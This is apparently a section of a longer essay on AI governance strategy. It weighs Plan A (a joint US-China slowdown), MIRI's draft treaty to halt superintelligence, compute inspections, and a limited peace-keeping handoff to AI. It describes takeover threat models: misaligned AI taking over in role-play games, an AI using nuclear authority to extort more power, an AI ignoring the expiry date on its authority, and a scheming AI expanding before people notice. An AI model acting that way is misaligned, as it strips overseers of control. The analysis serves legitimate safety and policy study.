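| Aschenbrenner (2020) | A longer dangerous period | Possibly a lower hazard in each year | Fast passage through the stages, if haste raises the yearly hazard by less than it saves in time |
| Redwood Research | Lost lead and outside dangers | Better alignment, judgment and testing | More time first if possible, and otherwise full deference to barely capable enough AI |

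## Can the danger be contained before or without a full handoff?

In these models of delay, the outside danger lasts until AI systems have enough authority to end it. If people could remove most of the danger themselves, a project could hand over authority more slowly or not at all. Governments could slow AI development everywhere and transfer authority later, or stop development for decades. A project could also transfer only the authority needed to keep the peace.

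### Slow down together, then transfer

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, released *AI 2040*, a plan for slowing down first. It describes, year by year, how the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario assumes that the American government makes good decisions, but other countries in it pursue their own interests and cheat when that benefits them.

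The deal begins in 2029, when AI training stops for about six months while the two governments set up inspections. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the controls in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that both can audit. Alexander thinks this is feasible because only a few companies design or make AI chips, and the largest data centers use as much electricity as a whole power plant produces. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

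Training then resumes under a shared ceiling on capability, which the United States and China raise at the same rate. Developers must publish their research methods, though not the weights of their leading models. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that constant public scrutiny would catch dangerous work much faster than auditors who visit once a month. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the other's new data centers. The chips in them could be designed to stop working unless the rival keeps sending a code. Alternatively, the United States could build its data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them with less risk of a world war.

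In the mid-2030s the two countries pause again, when AI is about as good as the best human experts. They keep the systems in secure data centers, have AI from other companies and countries monitor everything the systems do, and pay testers to try to defeat the monitoring. Under these controls, vast numbers of AI copies work on alignment. If the copies don't solve it, the pause can continue indefinitely.

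Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AI systems are aligned, they hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. The systems get the final say over matters like nuclear weapons, and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. The American president and China's leader still make day-to-day decisions. Alexander thinks the systems could then take until 2100 to build superintelligence safely if they needed to.

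AI systems would already have a great deal of influence before this last step, even though it looks like a one-time transfer. By 2036 or 2037 in the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and AI forecasters advise voters and politicians. So the plan includes years in which AI systems are partly empowered, which is the period that the argument against a gradual handoff warns about. During those years, human control of chips is supposed to keep the hazard rate low, so that no AI needs the authority to stop everyone else.

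### What slowing down costs

Alexander thinks the greatest danger of going too slowly is that the deal collapses. He points out that the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, while the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The next danger is cheating. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach runaway AI progress. Training also takes less computing power over time, and once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, rivals who don't trust each other can no longer verify a deal.

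Alexander adds that while people delay AI to make it safer, they remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that it might prevent. The scenario's main text leaves this out. He thinks that because of these dangers alone, a delay could be justified for decades at most, not centuries.

Kokotajlo worries most about regulators approving an AI that they wrongly believe is safe, especially in the first years of the deal. According to 80,000 Hours, the group behind the plan gives something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports individual estimates of 3 to 15 percent for the plan happening, and a roughly 48 percent chance, from the group's own analysis, that the deal would collapse or become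 seriously impaired within ten years.

That sounds like a poor foundation for a ten-year delay, but a failed deal isn't the same as a catastrophe. Suppose that a rushed transfer today would end in disaster half the time, which is slightly more hopeful than Kokotajlo's view of what happens in a race. Suppose also that the deal has a 52 percent chance of lasting ten years, that a transfer at the end carries a 5 percent risk, and that a failed deal leads back to the rushed transfer. The chance of survival is then

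0.52 × 0.95 + 0.48 × 0.50, or about 73 percent.

If a failed deal led to disaster 80 percent of the time, perhaps because companies had built so many chips in the meantime, the overall chance of avoiding disaster would still be 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for the rushed transfer. A fragile deal can therefore be worth trying even when it is nearly as likely to fail as to last.

Kokotajlo's 15 percent is harder to reconcile with the estimate of 48. With a 5 percent risk at the final transfer, the total is 15 percent only if a failed deal ends in disaster about a quarter of the time. He expects a failed deal to leave the world better prepared, because researchers would have learned more about alignment, and an impaired deal might still achieve most of its purpose. Even so, his estimate looks optimistic for someone who thinks losing control is more likely than not in a race.

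His group has also run about 100 role-playing exercises in which people act as governments, companies and AI systems. In about ten of them, the United States and China had agreed in principle to something like Plan A, and these went better on average. But in about two games, players limited computing power without learning what anyone was using it for. Researchers had too little access to AI to make much progress on alignment. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another game, the AI systems were aligned but the American president became a dictator. The results depend on what the players and organizers already believed, so they are weak evidence about the odds, but the failures show how a long delay can leave the step risk almost unchanged if nobody can use the time to learn.

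Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy when it assumes the political change that the policy depends on. If the chance of a deal is at most one in five, a project about to hand over authority will probably have to decide without one. It would then face the full hazard rate, and Plan A's reasons for patience would not apply.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should start slowing AI progress on its own. He suggests requiring AI companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for research and training, which currently take perhaps half. He guesses this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. He expects it to slow China too, because Chinese developers copy many American ideas. Slower progress would give a project more time before the danger grew, though it wouldn't remove the AI that people already have.

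### Stop for decades

In 2017, MIRI expected an aligned AGI to supply the technology for ending the acute risk period. It now wants governments to stop anyone from building such systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on its technical governance team have drafted a treaty for this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. They write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, and that relying on early AGI to do it would be an irresponsible gamble.

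MIRI still wants a long stable period, but it now wants a coalition of states to bring it about, and the coalition would have to take charge before AGI exists. Although MIRI did the most to explain why someone must end the acute risk period, its current position therefore gives little support to handing authority to AI soon, in stages or all at once.

The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing AI systems, and developers could still build specialized ones, such as those for self-driving cars.

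To enforce these limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. The coalition would trace them through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, spying and surprise inspections. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring for them.

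The coalition would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method might come from illegal research. If a government openly broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI projects.

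The halt would have to be global. By their estimate, the United States would gain only about six months by stopping alone before a Chinese company caught up. A deal between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The restrictions would end only after alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods worked, which could take decades.

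While it lasted, a halt would reduce the hazard rate more than Plan A, because nobody would be training more capable AI. It would not remove dangerous models that people had already downloaded. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if an existing AI could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would be more invasive. They wrote the treaty in late 2025, and their case for stopping early weakens the longer governments wait.

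A halt also postpones the step risk without necessarily reducing it. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the AI Futures Project would prefer a halt over Plan A if the deal were stable and if more capable AI did little to help with safety. The project is unsure, but thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade. If that is right, alignment research would have to progress quickly without help from better AI. One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement suggested using the time to enhance human intelligence. One of the plan's authors replied that raising the intelligence of the whole population would take at least 40 years, and that smarter people might also build superintelligence faster.

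Another weakness is that a country that left the treaty could immediately start using the chips again. One proposal in the same discussion was to destroy many of the chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. Its proponent estimated that rebuilding everything and training leading AI again would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate another deal. The plan's author answered that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would then be more dangerous, because nobody else would be moving ahead. The reply was that chips mostly wear out after about five years, and that countries willing to blow up their own factories would probably bomb a hidden project if they found it.

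### Could better algorithms defeat the controls?

Both plans would fail if someone discovered how to build superintelligence with very few chips. Another reader of the AI Futures Project announcement thought that researchers would probably find and publish such a method, and wanted criminal penalties for sharing advanced AI research. Plan A would instead make research public. When a commenter asked about a case where both governments knew such a method and could run it in secret, the reader conceded that extinction would still be very likely within three years. Keeping research secret would mainly delay the discovery.

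Kokotajlo's group replies in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that there have been few sudden leaps to AI designs that need far less computing power than the leading systems use, and that it is unclear why Plan A would make such leaps more common. The group also points out that the plan tries to slow research on algorithms. A podcaster reports that one of the plan's authors has conceded that regulators would have to do most of the slowing, because publishing everything would not discourage researchers enough.

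The history of AI gives some support to the point about sudden leaps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about seven. A hidden project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips would need a cut by a factor of nearly 70 to make up for its disadvantage in a single leap.

Ordinary research progress may be the greater threat. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little under four years, the hidden 1.5 percent of chips could train anything the world's entire stock could have trained at the start. After ten years, the 16 chips anyone may keep unmonitored could match about 945,000 today. If the deal slowed the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.5, the hidden project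 would need a little over ten years. The group's estimate of more than a decade therefore depends heavily on slowing research, which is much harder to inspect than a data center.

One skeptic in the online discussion doubted that regulation of this kind could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and had more confidence in governments' ability to control physical objects. The skeptic imagined one way the regulation might fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI seem slightly smarter. Other companies copy the method before the understaffed American regulator gets an answer from India, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over such a small improvement.

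Tom Davidson has proposed restricting new data centers while allowing more progress in algorithms. If a deal broke down, rivals would then not have huge stocks of chips for a new race. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was a reasonable alternative, but he prefers to let chips accumulate because people can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also argues that anyone who fears a small hidden project should fear the current race even more, because if such a project could build superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do it in a few months with their far larger data centers.

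That is a good reason to prefer a leaky deal to no deal, but it doesn't show that the deal would hold for a decade. *Additional research for Plan A* says the group's members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain substantially uncertain. If powerful AI soon needs only a few chips, inspections will no longer reduce the hazard rate much, and there will be a stronger case for quickly creating an AI that can stop everyone else.

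### Transfer only the job of keeping the peace

A project that can't get a treaty could still limit its AI systems to a few tasks. MIRI described an early version of this idea, task-directed AGI, in 2017. The limit makes an AI less dangerous if something goes wrong, but the approach works only if those tasks are enough to end the acute risk period.

The 2026 proposal for AI systems with minimal goals, which would keep the peace and leave long-run questions for later, also restricts the systems to conservative means. For example, they would learn what people value by interviewing them rather than by simulating them or studying scans of their brains.

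The limits on goals and means go together. An AI may be aligned in familiar situations but fail in strange ones, so it should avoid creating them. More ambitious goals would require a much better understanding of human values, and getting that understanding would probably require technology the AI isn't supposed to use yet.

These limits could reduce the step risk, because an AI that avoids radical changes has fewer chances to cause a disaster with good intentions. But an AI that sticks to conservative means may lose to a rogue superintelligence that has no such limits and is willing to build new weapons or copy itself everywhere. Letting the AI drop those limits in an emergency would require people to trust its judgment in the strange situations the limits were meant to avoid.

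The systems might need fewer emergency powers if they could negotiate a general slowdown. The proposal suggests that rivals might trust the systems more readily than they trust people, because they could inspect the systems' code. One reader objected that today's AI systems are trained rather than written as code, and that they can't interpret their own weights. Rivals could therefore inspect every weight in such a system without learning its goals.

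Even a misaligned AI would have some reason to slow down, since it couldn't be sure a more powerful successor would share its goals. But it would also have a reason to expand quickly, before people discovered what it was doing. Sudden growth after a handoff would therefore be a warning sign, while a slowdown would be only mildly reassuring.

A Forethought essay argues instead for a broader handoff to AI systems that reflect carefully on moral philosophy, because they would probably be more virtuous than people, better at making decisions, and less likely to commit a moral catastrophe. If so, keeping long-run questions in human hands also has risks. But a project would need much more evidence to trust an AI's moral philosophy than to trust its network defense. A Plan A co-author agreed with a critic that philosophical competence may be very hard to produce and may not come with greater intelligence.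 A limited handoff lets a project act before it knows whether an AI's moral philosophy can be trusted.

### Can people limit the authority or get it back?

How much authority an AI needs depends on what people have already brought under control. Suppose that nearly all powerful chips are in licensed data centers and need a code at regular intervals to keep working. An AI that held the codes could stop every licensed project without commanding any soldiers. To stop a hidden project, it would still have to search private buildings and send someone to destroy what it found. Without the treaty, it might have to do this all over the world. Slowing down first can therefore reduce the authority a project eventually has to transfer, and with it some of the step risk.

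Some authority is dangerous to give an AI, however narrowly people define it. An AI that decides whether to launch nuclear missiles could threaten to launch them unless people gave it more power. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the AI systems let people run the policy layer because the systems are fully aligned, not because people could overrule them. The division between the two layers therefore gives no protection if the systems are disloyal.

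The same problem affects handing authority back. A project could set an expiry date on the AI's authority, but an AI able to stop every state could also ignore the date. A promise to return authority helps only if the AI is honest, though it could still be valuable then because an honest AI might turn out to have poor judgment. The proposal for minimal AI also suggests a security reason for returning decisions to people. Someone who steals an AI's weights can test ways of manipulating it on copies, which is much harder to do with a human leader.

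People would also have to be ready to take over, but they may be out of practice. The reader who doubted that keeping human institutions would be enough also noted that people usually delegate the hardest decisions first, and that their reviews of the AI's plans may still sound competent long after their skills have faded. If the AI does well, the loss stays hidden, and continuing to train people looks like a waste of money. The reader did not know what adequate practice would involve.

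Finally, returning authority can restart the acute risk period. If the AI has been holding back rogue systems and hostile states, someone else has to do that job once the AI no longer has authority. A working inspection agency could take over control of chips, but rival governments with no treaty might go straight back to racing. The best time to return authority would be after such an agency had shown it could find hidden projects without the AI's help.

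Being able to take authority back still has some value for a project deciding when to transfer it. Suppose a transfer carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, with 6 points from scheming and 4 from poor judgment. If people could take authority back in time to prevent half the disasters from poor judgment, the risk would fall to 8 percent. With an outside hazard of 6 percent a year, that reduction would justify a little over four months of extra preparation.
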